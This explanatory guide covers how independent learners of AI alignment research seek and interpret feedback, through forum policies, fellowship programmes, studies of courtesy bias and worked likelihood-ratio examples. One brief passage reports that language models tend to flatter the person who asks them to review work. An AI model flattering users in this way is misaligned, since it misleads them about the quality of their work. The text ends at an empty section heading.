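# How unaffiliated learners of AI alignment get outside feedback on their work

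## What outside feedback is and what it can tell a learner

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and how to notice when they pursue something else. Much of it consists of experiments on small, freely available models, and there are free introductory tutorials, so people can learn it at home. An unaffiliated learner is someone who does this without a supervisor, employer or programme that reviews their work. Outside feedback is any reaction to the learner's work from a person who had no part in producing it, such as a page of criticism, a one-line comment or a rejected application. Learners also draw conclusions from silence, sometimes correctly, although it doesn't count as feedback under this definition.

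In many sciences, a newcomer can send a paper to a journal, where an editor and referees have to look at it. Alignment researchers mostly skip journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that trains its own young researchers, funds them and lets them publish their own work. In the same article, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explains that people who expect human-level AI within two years are in too much of a hurry to spend time writing. A learner can therefore publish on the same sites as professionals, and just as quickly, but with no guarantee that anyone will read the work.

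### One experiment, three questions

In an invented but ordinary case, a software developer with no ties to any lab spends a weekend on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces its output. She starts with an exercise for newcomers from Neel Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025). She has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through a small open model, records its internal activations at a middle layer, and subtracts the sad average from the happy average. The difference is a "steering vector". When she adds it to the activations while the model writes, another language model rates the text as happier. She then goes beyond the exercise, finds that the model also agrees more readily with false statements when the vector is added, and writes two pages about it.

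Real learners do much the same. In *Why I'm Doing This*, ostegm set out to use an open model with three billion parameters to replicate findings by the AI company Anthropic. The learner reported early signs that steering worked, and kept a blog partly in the hope of getting feedback.

Outside feedback can tell the developer whether her work contains an error. Nanda's notes describe two known traps in this exercise. The first token of a prompt tends to have extremely large activations, so it should be left out of the averages. The strength at which the vector is added also changes the model's behaviour a great deal, so one should try many strengths. If she kept the first token or tried only one strength, her finding about false statements may be an artefact. Her own confidence won't settle the matter, since, as Nanda warns, feeling convinced of a result is very different from the result being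 true. A language model might spot the mistake. Nanda suggests telling it that somebody else wrote the text, because it tends to flatter the person who asks. In September 2025 he thought such models struggled to beat experts but often beat novices, and he expected that advice to date quickly.

Even if the experiment is clean, the direction may not be worth pursuing, because somebody may have done it already or the field may have lost interest. Nanda describes a run of fads in interpretability, including small refinements of sparse autoencoders (a tool that breaks a model's activations into a few simpler components), and he counts papers he was involved in. Newcomers who are catching up on old papers often don't notice that a fad has ended. Researchers call the ability to pick good problems taste, and it is slow to learn because the results of a choice arrive long after one has made it. Nanda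 thinks a mentor speeds this up a lot. He also thinks beginners should not worry about taste at first and should spend their first few weeks of research on throwaway projects of one to five days. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't tell the developer what to work on after those weeks.

She also wants to know whether she is good enough to go on, apply somewhere, or leave her job. A weekend's work is only weak evidence either way, because good researchers write bugs and a beginner can get a clean result from an easy exercise. Nanda says hiring managers look for evidence that is hard to fake, above all a public record of research. Building that record takes several projects.

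A comment can answer one of these questions and leave the others open. For example, in *StefanHex's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher StefanHex posted a "weekend-experiment" asking whether it means much that sparse autoencoders explain most of the variance in a model's activations. He compared them with k-means clustering, a much cruder method that sorts the activations into groups, and clustering seemed to do suspiciously well. One commenter wrote that this seemed concerning. Another, Josh Engels, tried to reproduce the result on an open model called Pythia and could explain only 60% of the variance. The figure rose to 72% when he used StefanHex's formula, so he suspected the formula.

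Engels had correctly found that StefanHex calculated unexplained variance by one definition and compared it with benchmark figures that used another. After the fix, clustering explained 72 to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders and less than the better ones. StefanHex judged the result to be evidence neither for nor against the method. The correction didn't settle whether sparse autoencoders deserve more work. It also gave StefanHex no reason to change careers, though a beginner who received the same correction might well draw that conclusion about herself.

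### What insiders get without asking

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) gives a detailed count of everyday feedback inside an organisation, though in software engineering. It covers engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Nobody there can add code to the live product until colleagues have reviewed it. There are usually two reviewers, and in 70% of reviews the reviewer has more experience at the firm than the code's author. Engineers received an average of 6.5 comments on each self-contained change to the code. The comments averaged 16 words and usually gave reasons.

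Even when review was compulsory, engineers got more feedback if they sat near their teammates. While the offices were open, engineers whose whole team worked in one building got 23.9% more comments than engineers whose team was split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Most of that advantage disappeared when the offices closed in 2020, and Emanuel and colleagues estimate that proximity increased comments by 18.3%. The lost comments were disproportionately ones that a machine-learning classifier judged useful, and new hires and young engineers lost the most. Helping also took time away from experienced engineers' own work, and they wrote less code when they sat near their teammates.

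These are programmers at one firm, and code review is narrower than advice on research. Still, if being a ten-minute walk apart reduces feedback that much among colleagues whose managers expect them to give it, a learner who knows none of their possible readers is at a large disadvantage.

Even within universities, many doctoral students get little time with their supervisors. Nature (2025) surveyed more than 3,700 doctoral students, and about half said their supervisor spent less than an hour a week with them. The share was 61% in the United Kingdom and 60% in Germany. In the United States, it was 273 of 568 students (Nature Portfolio, 2025). The students estimated the hours themselves, and the question covered only supervisors. It therefore excluded lab mates and casual conversations with colleagues, which may provide a good share of the help students get.

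A mentor who meets a student for an hour a week can give better feedback on the direction of the work than a stranger who sees one finished write-up, because the mentor remembers what the student tried last month. When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made, and he considers pressing people to drop a failing project among the most valuable things he does. He adds that plenty of mentors are not great researchers and may have poor taste themselves.

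### The channels and the programmes

An unaffiliated learner can seek outside feedback in several ways. The most visible is to post on a public forum, usually LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the more selective AI Alignment Forum, where anyone may reply but no reply is guaranteed. Draft review means asking a particular person to read the work, before or after it is posted. A learner can also make this request by cold email to a researcher they have never met. One-to-one conversations take place at conferences, in researchers' office hours and in career-advising calls. Discord and Slack communities suit shorter questions during the work. Reading groups and local groups mostly discuss other people's papers, but members can bring their own work or at least check their understanding of the papers. Nanda considers collaborators of this sort much easier to find than a mentor.

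The remaining channel is applying to a programme, meaning a selective fellowship, course or mentored project scheme in AI safety. Somebody has to assess the applicant, even if the applicant hears little of that assessment.

MATS is the programme that learners mention most. Its fellows typically work full-time for several months, write a paper and meet a more experienced researcher every week. Its places are divided into streams, each run by one mentor or team of mentors, who often have their own selection process. Nanda runs one stream. According to his MATS profile page, *Neel Nanda*, he leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has about 50 alumni. SPAR offers part-time, remote research projects with a mentor. The Astra Fellowship places people full-time at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Pivotal runs a research fellowship in London, and LASR Labs,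 also in London, puts participants into small teams that each write a paper. PIBBSS looks for researchers from other disciplines. ARENA teaches engineering skills and publishes its exercises online for anyone to use.

BlueDot is a less daunting place to start because it runs courses for people new to the field. Participants in its March 2024 AI Alignment course finished with a four-week project of their own. Courtney Sims wrote hers up for other anxious software engineers in *Using Neuroscope to explore LLM interpretability*.

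### Response rate, quality and informativeness

A channel's response rate is the share of requests or posts that receive a substantive answer, so a "nice post!" doesn't count. The quality of an answer depends on whether it is correct, specific and backed by reasons, and whether the learner can act on it. Informativeness is how much an outcome should change the learner's estimate of the work or of her own level. Silences and rejections can be informative even though they contain no advice.

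The three often don't occur together. The developer's friends will nearly always reply, and one of them may send a page of sensible suggestions about her prose that doesn't help her find out whether the vector does what she claims. A stranger could tell her nearly everything she needs in one line, such as "I left out the first token and the effect went away", but most strangers will never send her one.

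The likelihood ratio puts a number on informativeness. It is how probable an outcome is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of sound beginner posts get no comment and 80% of unsound ones get none. The developer posts her write-up, thinks it as likely sound as not, and hears nothing. The ratio for silence is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. To update, she multiplies her odds by it:

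odds before × likelihood ratio = odds after

1 × 0.75 = 0.75

Odds of 0.75 to 1 are a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%. Counting posts gives the same answer. If 60 of 100 sound posts and 80 of 100 unsound posts get no comments, then 60 of the 140 posts without comments are sound. Getting no comments may have ruined her week, but it should only have lowered her estimate of the probability that her post was sound from 50% to 43%.

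Other outcomes would change her belief by different amounts. The figures in this table are also invented, and each row starts with her 50% confident that the experiment is sound.

| Outcome | Chance if sound | Chance if unsound | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comment on the post | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 43% |
| Some comment, before she has read it | 40% | 20% | 2 | 67% |
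| A friend praises the work | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| A stranger reruns the code and confirms the result | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 91% |

The friend's praise is nearly worthless as evidence because the friend would have given it anyway. People asked for an opinion tend to give a kinder one than they hold, which is called courtesy bias. *Research Without Permission*, written by a newcomer, makes the same point without any arithmetic, and explains that comments from strangers were valuable because they "had no reason to protect me". That seems right, though strangers can also be polite, and one who dislikes a post can leave without commenting. The last row shows the opposite case, an outcome that almost never happens but resolves most of the uncertainty when it does.

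The result depends on the two percentages, and for silence it isn't obvious which should be larger. Perhaps readers skip weak posts, but some people feel compelled to correct mistakes and have nothing to say about a correct, modest result. If the two invented rates are swapped, so that 80% of sound posts and 60% of unsound ones go unanswered, the same silence raises her belief from 50% to 57%.

The ratio also applies to only one claim at a time. Engels's correction was close to decisive on whether StefanHex's comparison contained an error, but its ratio was near 1 on whether StefanHex was any good. Expert verdicts can also be weak evidence because experts disagree. Nanda points to an experiment at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in which an independent committee would have rejected half of the papers chosen as spotlights. A rejection from a programme is even harder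 to interpret, because good applicants may be turned away for lack of places.

If the developer posts the same two pages on a second forum and again hears nothing, she also can't simply multiply by 0.75 a second time, which would take her down to 36%. That would be correct only if the two silences were independent, given whether the work is sound. They probably aren't, since a dull title, for example, would have put readers off on both forums.

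## What makes a comment useful, and how the request shapes it

Suppose the developer's two pages on steering vectors get three replies. One reader writes "Really interesting, keep going!" Another tells her to try a bigger model. The third has opened her notebook and noticed that her code counts any answer beginning with "Yes" as agreement. This miscounts some answers, because the steered model is so cheerful that it sometimes begins with "Yes! Great question!" and then explains that the statement is false.

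The third reply is the one she can use, because it names a specific problem she can check by reading the answers and counting again. It also depends on what she did, since the reader would have had no reason to write it if she had scored the answers properly. "Try a bigger model" may be good advice, but it is hardly better evidence than a friend's praise, because people can say it of almost any weekend experiment. A quick way to tell whether a comment responds to the work is to imagine it under somebody else's write-up and ask whether it would look out of place.

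### When feedback helps and when it harms

Psychologists, economists and management researchers have studied feedback for decades, mostly among students, employees and paid volunteers. None of the studies below sampled people learning alignment research, so their numbers are at best a rough guide.

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback on how people had done a task improved their performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who got feedback did better than about 66% of those who got none. But in more than a third of cases, feedback made performance worse. Sampling error didn't explain the harm, and neither did bad news, since Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that telling people about a failure affects performance differently,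 on average, than telling them about a success.

They thought the difference depended on where feedback directs people's attention. In a passage reproduced in LX Research's *Performance support*, they expect large gains when the task is familiar and the feedback points to a gap between the work and a standard, without drawing attention to the person. By this theory, "you left the first token in your averages" should help the developer more than "you clearly have a talent for this". But they called the theory preliminary, and research is not a familiar task for a beginner, so even a good comment may help her less than the theory suggests.

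Consistent with this, the education paper *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) found that the effect of feedback depended heavily on how much information it contained. Across the 435 studies it analyzed, 17% of the effects were negative, a much smaller share than Kluger and DeNisi had found.

There is less agreement about criticism. Emma Heine and colleagues reviewed 173 studies of feedback at work. According to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Performance feedback* (2025), they found that praise consistently improved performance, while criticism did so only under particular conditions or when the employee and supervisor had a good relationship. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that positive and negative feedback work equally well on average. It would also be a problem for unaffiliated learners, who get much of their criticism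 from people they have never met. In Macquarie University's *Your annual review isn’t helping*, Heine suggests that goal setting and the manager's credibility can help where the relationship is missing. A learner can at least say what she is trying to find out, and look up who is criticising her before deciding how much weight to give the criticism.

### Courtesy bias

In *Performance-Feedback*, Benoît, Perry and Reuben (2026) measured how much kinder people's comments are when the writer will read them. In August 2022 they had 847 people in the United Kingdom write a short piece inspired by a picture. Ten strangers graded each piece from 1 to 5. The writers never saw those grades, but most received written comments from one of the graders. In a comparison group, graders instead explained their reasoning in confidence.

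A language model then scored the tone of every comment from −1 to +1. For pieces with a grade of 1 or 2, confidential comments averaged about −0.4, while comments addressed to the writer averaged about 0. The comments that writers of these weak pieces received were as positive as the confidential comments on middling pieces. The difference disappeared for the best pieces, presumably because there was nothing to soften. A second tool for scoring tone gave similar results.

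Courtesy bias is largest where a learner most needs to know the truth. A mild, pleasant comment might follow from decent or poor work, and a warm one is also weaker evidence of good work than it sounds.

The writers seemed to allow for politeness in the comments they received. They generally raised their estimates of their grades after favorable comments and lowered them after unfavorable ones, but by too little. One writer expected an average grade of 2 and received a comment that called the piece "a good attempt", found it enjoyable and said the flow was muddled in places. An optimist could have read that as a 4. The writer raised the estimate to 2.3, which was sensible because the grade behind the comment was a 3. A learner who ignored all praise because of courtesy bias would make the mistake of adjusting too little even worse.

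These graders were anonymous, so they had no reason to worry about meeting the writer. People may well be more courteous in person. Benoît and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people tended to lie when rating someone's attractiveness face to face.

Some people avoid the awkwardness by saying nothing. Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *“Just Letting You Know…” Underestimating Others’ Desire for Constructive Feedback*, sent out a survey administrator with food or lipstick on their face, and only 2.6% of people mentioned it. In five further experiments with 1,984 participants, people underestimated how much others wanted constructive feedback. They judged this better when they first considered the other person's point of view. Journals have retracted other papers by co-author Francesca Gino, so it is safer to treat this one only as supporting evidence. Still, a learner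 can easily say outright that she would like to hear what is wrong.

### Asking for advice

Concrete comments seem to lead to better revisions. Benoît and colleagues gave 188 of their writers a chance to revise, and 37% took it. The revised pieces' average score rose from 3.09 to 3.27 when new graders scored them, while the unrevised pieces stayed at about 3.1. Among the revisers, comments that were one standard deviation more concrete went with a further 0.11 points. But the writers chose whether to revise, and concrete comments weren't assigned at random, so some of the gain could have another cause.

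People may get more concrete comments if they ask for "advice" instead of "feedback". *Why asking for advice is more effective than asking for feedback* (Yoon, Blunden and colleagues, 2019) reports four experiments, including one in an executive education classroom. In another, the researchers asked 200 people to comment on a job application letter, requesting "feedback" from some and "advice" from others. Those asked for advice were more critical and suggested more that the applicant could act on. The researchers, quoted in Thrive Global's *Ask for advice instead of feedback*, explain that a request for feedback makes people concentrate on judging the recipient. Blunden adds, in an Advisory Board article (2022), that advice may feel less critical to give because it is about the future, which could help kinder people let down their guard.

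Blunden, Kristal and colleagues later repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Eliciting Advice Instead of Feedback Improves Developmental Input*. They ran a preregistered field experiment covering 27,432 comments and two laboratory studies with 806 participants in total. Asking for advice again produced more concrete and actionable comments, and independent raters judged concrete comments more useful. The effect looks solid, but this isn't an independent replication, because all four people who wrote the 2019 article also worked on this one. Raters' opinions of usefulness are also weaker evidence than an improvement in someone's work.

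A learner has reason to be careful with this trick. Yoon and colleagues say that novices may do better asking for feedback, because beginners tend to find specific criticism less motivating. That matters if one harsh reply would end the project, but less if the learner is about to spend a month building on a result that might be a scoring error.

The other reason is that advice may not reveal what the person giving it thinks of the project overall. Someone who thinks the developer's project is hopeless can still offer two sensible suggestions for improving it, and the developer may come away encouraged. If she wants to know whether to carry on, she should ask that.

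### Rewriting "any thoughts on my project?"

If a learner sends a link and asks only "any thoughts on my project?", the reader has to work out what the project is, which part the learner is unsure about and how blunt to be, so the easiest reply is a compliment.

Suppose the developer has now read the answers by hand and fixed her scoring. With invented figures, her request could look like this:

> I built a steering vector from 32 happy and 32 sad prompts and added it to a small open model. The model then agreed with 46 of 100 false statements, up from 31 without the vector. Five random vectors of the same length gave 29 to 34. The linked notebook reruns everything in ten minutes on a free GPU. My main doubt is about the prompts. A language model wrote them, and in many of the happy ones somebody accepts an offer, so I may have built an "agreeing" vector. Without those prompts, the figure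 drops to 40. I have one free weekend. Would you spend it collecting passages written by people, or repeating this on a larger model? I want to do whichever is more likely to make the effect go away.

The summary is four sentences long, and a reader who stops after the second still knows the result. The notebook lets a sceptical reader rerun the result and look for mistakes, much as Josh Engels did when he tried to reproduce StefanHex's figures. The random vectors address an obvious objection, that pushing the model in any direction would make it more agreeable.

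Stating her own best objection shows the reader that criticism is welcome. Writing it down also led her to test it before asking, and the effect shrank when she removed the offers. If a test takes ten minutes, she should usually run it herself and save the request for something that takes more work. Stating the objection has a drawback, though, because a polite reader may simply agree with it and stop looking for others. If she mostly wants to know what she has missed, she could save the objection for a second message.

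She asks one question, and the answer will determine how she spends her weekend. An experienced researcher may be able to answer in a line, such as "the prompts, I've had this problem with a refusal vector". Another might tell her to do neither until she has tested whether the model also agrees more with true statements, which would be even more useful because she hadn't thought of it. Someone could still reply "Both sound interesting!", but she can now see that this doesn't answer her question. But offering two options makes it harder for someone to recommend abandoning the work, so she might also ask them to say if they would drop it.

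The wording of the summary matters too. *Editing Advice for LessWrong Users* recommends short sentences, so that readers can dispute one point at a time, and no more hedging than the claim needs. It also warns against using "this" when the reader can't tell what it refers to. An earlier draft of the developer's message might have said "This could potentially suggest that mood may be related to agreement," which is too vague for anyone to dispute or correct. Replacing it with "The model agreed with 46 of 100 false statements, up from 31" gives readers a specific claim that they can correct if it is wrong.

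Before she sends the message, the developer should write down what she expects to hear, because otherwise she could easily feel afterwards that she had known the answer all along. She might put 75% on the reader choosing the prompts, and 60% on the effect surviving better ones. If the reader chooses the prompts, she has a plan for the weekend but has learned little about her result, since she expected that answer. If the reader says that passages written by people made no difference to a similar vector, she should become noticeably more confident that her effect is real.

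Benoît and colleagues could tell that their writers reacted too little only because the writers had stated their expectations beforehand. Writing down expectations takes about a minute, but the researchers didn't test whether it makes people react better, so the case for doing it rests on common sense.

A learner can post the same text on a forum or in a chat channel, or add a line about herself and email it to a stranger.

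### When two experts disagree

If the developer gets two answers, they may well conflict. One researcher might tell her that the effect will vanish once people write the prompts, while another expects it to survive. Because they disagree about a fact, she can find out who is right by collecting the passages and rerunning the notebook, without having to work out who is more senior. The disagreement also makes the experiment more attractive, because its result will surprise someone who knows the subject.

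Now suppose the first researcher says that steering small models is a dead end and that she should test large ones for deception, while the second expects the useful discoveries to come from small models. Nothing in her notebook will settle this disagreement, which is about research priorities, such as which methods will still work on much more capable systems and whether it is better to understand a model or to catch it misbehaving. Some of those are also questions of fact, but she can't answer them in a weekend, and perhaps nobody can yet.

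She can't always tell which sort of disagreement she is looking at. "I wouldn't bother with this" might mean that the result is probably wrong, or that it would be dull even if it were right. She can ask each researcher what result would change their mind. If both name the same experiment and expect different outcomes, she should run it. If neither can think of a result she could get that would matter, they are disagreeing about priorities.

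Two readers can also disagree about whether a piece of work is good without differing in any deeper way. In an illustration by Benoît and colleagues, each grader has a 60% chance of giving an essay a 4 and a 15% chance of giving it a 1 or a 2. If the developer gets one positive review and one negative one, she will probably learn more from asking a third person than from rereading those reviews.

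When two researchers disagree about what a learner should prioritize, it doesn't help to combine their suggestions, because a project halfway between their agendas may interest neither of them. She should ask for their reasons, bearing in mind that people often recommend the kind of work they do themselves. Then she can pick one direction for her next short project and try the other afterwards. Whichever she picks first, the other researcher can still tell her whether her controls are good.

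## Posting work on public forums

Learners can post their work on LessWrong after opening an account. A moderator must approve a new user's first post before it appears on the site.

### First posts on LessWrong

LessWrong's moderators read each new user's first post and first comment before either goes live. They tell newcomers who are starting to write that a first post is like a university application. They want the opening paragraphs to make the main point obvious and, ideally, give the strongest argument for it. They hold posts about AI to a particularly high standard because they receive so many. The moderators say they would like to give each newcomer a lot of guidance but don't have the time.

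A new user can publish one post a week and three comments a day. The comment limit loosens as the user gains karma, the points from other users' votes.

Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting much the same post, about an emergent AI they had discovered while chatting with a language model. The developer's sober account of 64 prompts goes into the same queue as those posts.

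There seems to be no published acceptance rate for first posts. Soon after moderators began checking new comments, one moderator counted about nine rejections a day, and two or three comments from newish users that met the standard. This was an early count, and the rate for posts may be quite different.

LessWrong puts rejected posts and comments on a public list, usually with some explanation. Before submitting anything, a learner can read a dozen of them in half an hour to see what the moderators dislike. In one rejection notice, the moderators advise the writer to try again with something short, built around the strongest argument. They say that they look for good reasoning, new evidence, a new and interesting point or a contribution to an earlier discussion, and that they can't review every AI essay thoroughly.

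A forum's rejection of a post is weak evidence about the experiment it describes. The moderator may have stopped reading at a vague opening paragraph, and probably no one reran the notebook. The learner can clarify the opening and submit the post again.

One user objected that comparing a first post to an application would make people revise for too long or abandon good ideas. Raemon similarly worried that the people who take such warnings most seriously may be the ones whose posts were already fine. A learner who has already revised a post several times should probably submit it.

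### Text written by language models

The rejection notice also warns against posts that may have been written by a language model. Under the policy LessWrong had adopted by March 2026, authors must put a model's text in a labelled block that names the model. The rule covers model text that a person later edited, as well as a person's own text that a model substantially revised. It doesn't cover code, or facts and arguments that the author found with a model's help and put into their own words. A model may also suggest changes to a few scattered sentences, but if it rewrites several in a row or adds paragraphs, the text belongs in a block. Detection software scores the text outside these blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score too high.

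LessWrong's moderators think it "pretty unlikely" that they would approve a newcomer's first post if it were made up largely of AI text, even if that text were labelled. The site's 2025 policy, which a newer one has mostly replaced, still carries a note that forbids first-time writers to use any AI text. Because the two rules differ slightly, the safe course for newcomers is to write the whole first post themselves.

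This is slightly awkward for the developer, whose post needs to show what the steered model wrote. The 2025 policy exempted labelled quotations when the model's text was itself the subject. A few sample answers in labelled blocks, surrounded by her own analysis, should be fine under the new rules too.

The moderators' main reason for the rule on model-written text is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. If a model added a claim that the author never believed, there is no point in asking the author why they are so confident of it. Learners have a further reason to follow the rule, because if a model supplied the reasoning, corrections teach them about the model's mistakes rather than their own.

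Neel Nanda objected to the policy in the comments. He often dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. He listed four posts he had written with substantial help from a model, including the guide the developer took her exercise from. The moderators replied that all four looked fine and that their software hadn't flagged any of them. A newcomer shouldn't count on the same treatment, because one moderator wrote that he didn't trust new users to judge whether they stand behind such text.

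### Who may post on the Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum shares its software and database with LessWrong but has far fewer writers. The forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, last updated in 2021, puts the number of members who can post and comment without review at 50 to 100. The administrators usually offer membership only after several existing members are excited about someone's work, and doing alignment work professionally isn't enough to qualify.

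A learner can get a post onto the AI Alignment Forum in two ways. She can publish it on LessWrong and hope that a forum member or administrator promotes it, in which case she can join the discussion of it on the Alignment Forum. Or she can submit it to the Alignment Forum directly. Reviewers there decide within three days, and if they reject the post, they send an explanation of at least one sentence. The post appears on LessWrong whatever they decide, though a new account presumably still has to pass LessWrong's check on first posts.

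The Alignment Forum promises only one sentence of feedback on a post, which is still more than either of the other forums promises. That sentence will mostly be about whether the post suits the Alignment Forum, which deliberately sets a higher standard than LessWrong, so a beginner can expect to be turned down and need not be discouraged.

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a user complained that they had applied three times and reached the team only when a personal contact asked on their behalf. The user learned how promotion worked about six months after first applying. Someone who had helped set up the forum replied in the discussion that researchers had almost unanimously refused to take part in an open forum because they expected most of the content to be poor. Both may be right, since established researchers can want restricted membership while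 outsiders struggle to find out how to join.

### The EA Forum

The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has AI among its main concerns. The forum's moderators filter less than LessWrong's do. They explain in the *Guide to norms on the Forum* that they generally keep a newcomer's first post off the front page until they have checked it for spam and broken rules. They would rather see an idea presented imperfectly than not at all, and they don't ask for expertise or credentials. A new user whose post hasn't appeared after 24 hours should contact them.

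Newer posts and posts with more karma rank higher on the EA Forum's front page. A post that gets no upvotes on its first day sinks below newer ones, and a specialist who visits at the weekend may never see it.

The guide allows people to write with AI help and post under their own names, but that passage is a few years old. The head of the forum's team described more recent practice in the discussion *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*. A detector called Pangram labels posts that seem to be AI-written, and the team decides case by case whether to move poor ones off the front page.

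A daily reader had started that discussion by complaining about 15 to 20 new posts a day with long, vague titles. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance, but had learned to expect that a long, complicated post from a brand-new user with no upvotes was written by a machine and would be a waste of time to read. Posts without a summary were hard to judge even when a person seemed to have written them. A newcomer's honest post can therefore go unread because of what other newcomers have posted. A short title that states the result, such as "Adding a happiness vector made a small model agree with more false statements", at least gives readers a quick reason to open the post.

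### Short posts, comments and study journals

Both forums also have a place for short, rough posts, called "quick takes" or "shortform". In the EA Forum's *New?*, a member of the team suggests that newcomers who are unsure about an idea first write a quick take and ask whether anyone would like to see a full post. Newcomers can also message the team for feedback.

A short post can get excellent feedback, as StefanHex's did when Josh Engels spotted the wrong formula. But StefanHex was already an interpretability researcher with readers, unlike a newcomer. For a beginner, the main advantage of a short post is that she loses less if nobody answers, since it takes an hour to write and a full post may take a weekend. A full post makes more sense once there are methods and controls for someone to check. If she writes only "steering towards happiness seems to make models agreeable", readers can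 only guess at what went wrong.

Commenting on other people's posts may be an even easier way to start. John Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, recommends leaving questions, disagreements and attempted summaries under the posts one is studying, because people often reply. Writers have a reason to read comments on their own posts, and they are likely to correct a learner who summarises their argument wrongly.

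Some learners keep a public study journal of what they read, tried and got stuck on. ostegm's blog is one example. Nobody seems to have counted how often such journals attract feedback. A journal can give a stranger some of the context a mentor has, because the stranger can look back at what the learner tried earlier. This only helps if each entry makes sense to someone who hasn't read the others. An entry that says only "More work on the vector today, still weird" doesn't invite a reply, but one that asks "The effect disappears at layer 20 and I expected it to grow, so what would you check?" might, even if the learner wrote the rest of it only for herself.

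Even if nobody replies, posting builds the public record of research that Nanda says hiring managers look for. It also makes the learner's early mistakes public, so a learner who would stop recording failures because others could read them is better off with a private notebook.

### How many votes and comments posts get

No one appears to have published a count of how many votes or comments new authors get on any of the three forums. The closest available source is *EA EDA* (2024), a user's analysis of everything posted on the EA Forum in 2023. The forum averaged 6.94 comments per post that year.

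A beginner shouldn't expect seven comments, because a few users and a few posts accounted for a great deal of the activity. In a hypothetical set of ten posts, if nine get one comment each and the tenth gets 60, the average is 6.9. Scandals and public quarrels in effective altruism also attracted many of the comments in 2023, so the average is a poor guide to how many a quiet post on steering vectors would get.

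The same analysis found large differences between topics. AI safety was the most common subject for posts but ranked third for comments, behind two topics about the effective altruism community itself. Among topics with at least 20 posts, criticism of effective altruist organisations had the second-highest average karma, and "Large Language Models" had the fourth-lowest. The analyst warns that these averages measure engagement more than approval. Comparing karma with a post that criticises an organisation is therefore a poor way for a learner to judge her own post about language models.

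A learner can misjudge how well her post was received if she compares its karma with that of older posts. *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* found that the average karma of EA Forum posts rose steadily for years and then levelled off somewhat, so the same score could be above average in one year and below average in another.

Chance may also affect how a post is received. In *LW anchoring experiment*, the writer Gwern tested whether the first comment on a LessWrong post affects the post's score. Starting in February 2012, he and other authors he had recruited flipped a coin after publishing a post to decide whether to comment "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" from a second account. They added a generic reason, such as "very interesting" or "not very interesting", but didn't actually vote.

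After a month, the eight posts with a favourable first comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with an unfavourable one averaged 21. One of the eight, by a writer called Yvain, had 120 karma, and without it their average falls to 33. With so few posts, this could easily be luck. If first comments had no effect, a difference this large would still turn up about one time in nine, or one in five without Yvain's post. Gwern also quotes *Social Influence Bias*, a much larger randomised experiment on a social news site, in which an artificial positive initial rating raised final ratings by 25% on average. An artificial negative rating had no lasting effect because other users corrected it. The difference between 15 karma and 20 is therefore too small for a learner to draw any conclusion from.

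### What to conclude from votes, comments and silence

The EA Forum's guide describes a vote on a post as a signal of what would be useful for others to read. It discourages people from upvoting because they like the author, or from strongly downvoting because they disagree. Comments also have a separate agreement vote, which doesn't affect karma or where a comment appears. An upvote on the developer's post therefore means roughly that other people should see it, and the voter may have liked the question without reading the methods.

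Votes are also anonymous, so she can't tell an interpretability researcher's upvote from that of someone who enjoyed the title. If her post gets 30 karma, she learns that the subject interests people and that she explained it well enough for them to want others to read it, but she learns much less about whether the vector does what she claims. A downvote is even harder to use, because it could be about the tone, the topic or a fatal error. The EA Forum encourages people to explain their downvotes but doesn't require it.

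A learner who posts her work can read a comment to see whether it responds to what she did. The number of comments is a poor measure of the work's quality, because twenty people can argue about whether a model can be happy without any of them checking her experiment's controls.

Silence is the response learners most often misread. The earlier example, in which silence lowered her confidence from 50% to 43%, did not account for whether a qualified reader had opened the post. Suppose, again with invented figures, that qualified readers comment on half of the sound posts they open and a fifth of the unsound ones. If one such reader is certain to open her post, the chance of silence is 50% if the post is sound and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.63, so her confidence should drop from 50% to 38%.

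Now suppose only one post in ten gets a qualified reader, and that sound and unsound posts are equally likely to get one:

chance of silence if sound = 1 − (0.10 × 0.50) = 0.95

chance of silence if unsound = 1 − (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.98

The ratio is 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97, so her confidence should drop only to 49%. The less likely it is that anyone suitable read the post, the less she can infer from silence.

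Wentworth writes that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because explaining what is wrong takes a lot of work and partly because there are too many posts to read. Silence is therefore only slight evidence that a post is weak, since researchers may simply not have had time for it. There is also some social pressure against quick negative comments. In Gwern's experiment, unexplained unfavourable comments ended up at about −6 karma, while equally empty favourable ones stayed near zero. Readers were right to dislike the unfavourable comments, but someone with a vague doubt about the developer's prompts may keep it to themselves.

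Wentworth adds that people are much more likely to say what they think if the author messages them to ask. If a post has no comments after a week, the author will probably learn more by writing to two or three suitable readers than by continuing to wait.

### Two people who asked the forum for help

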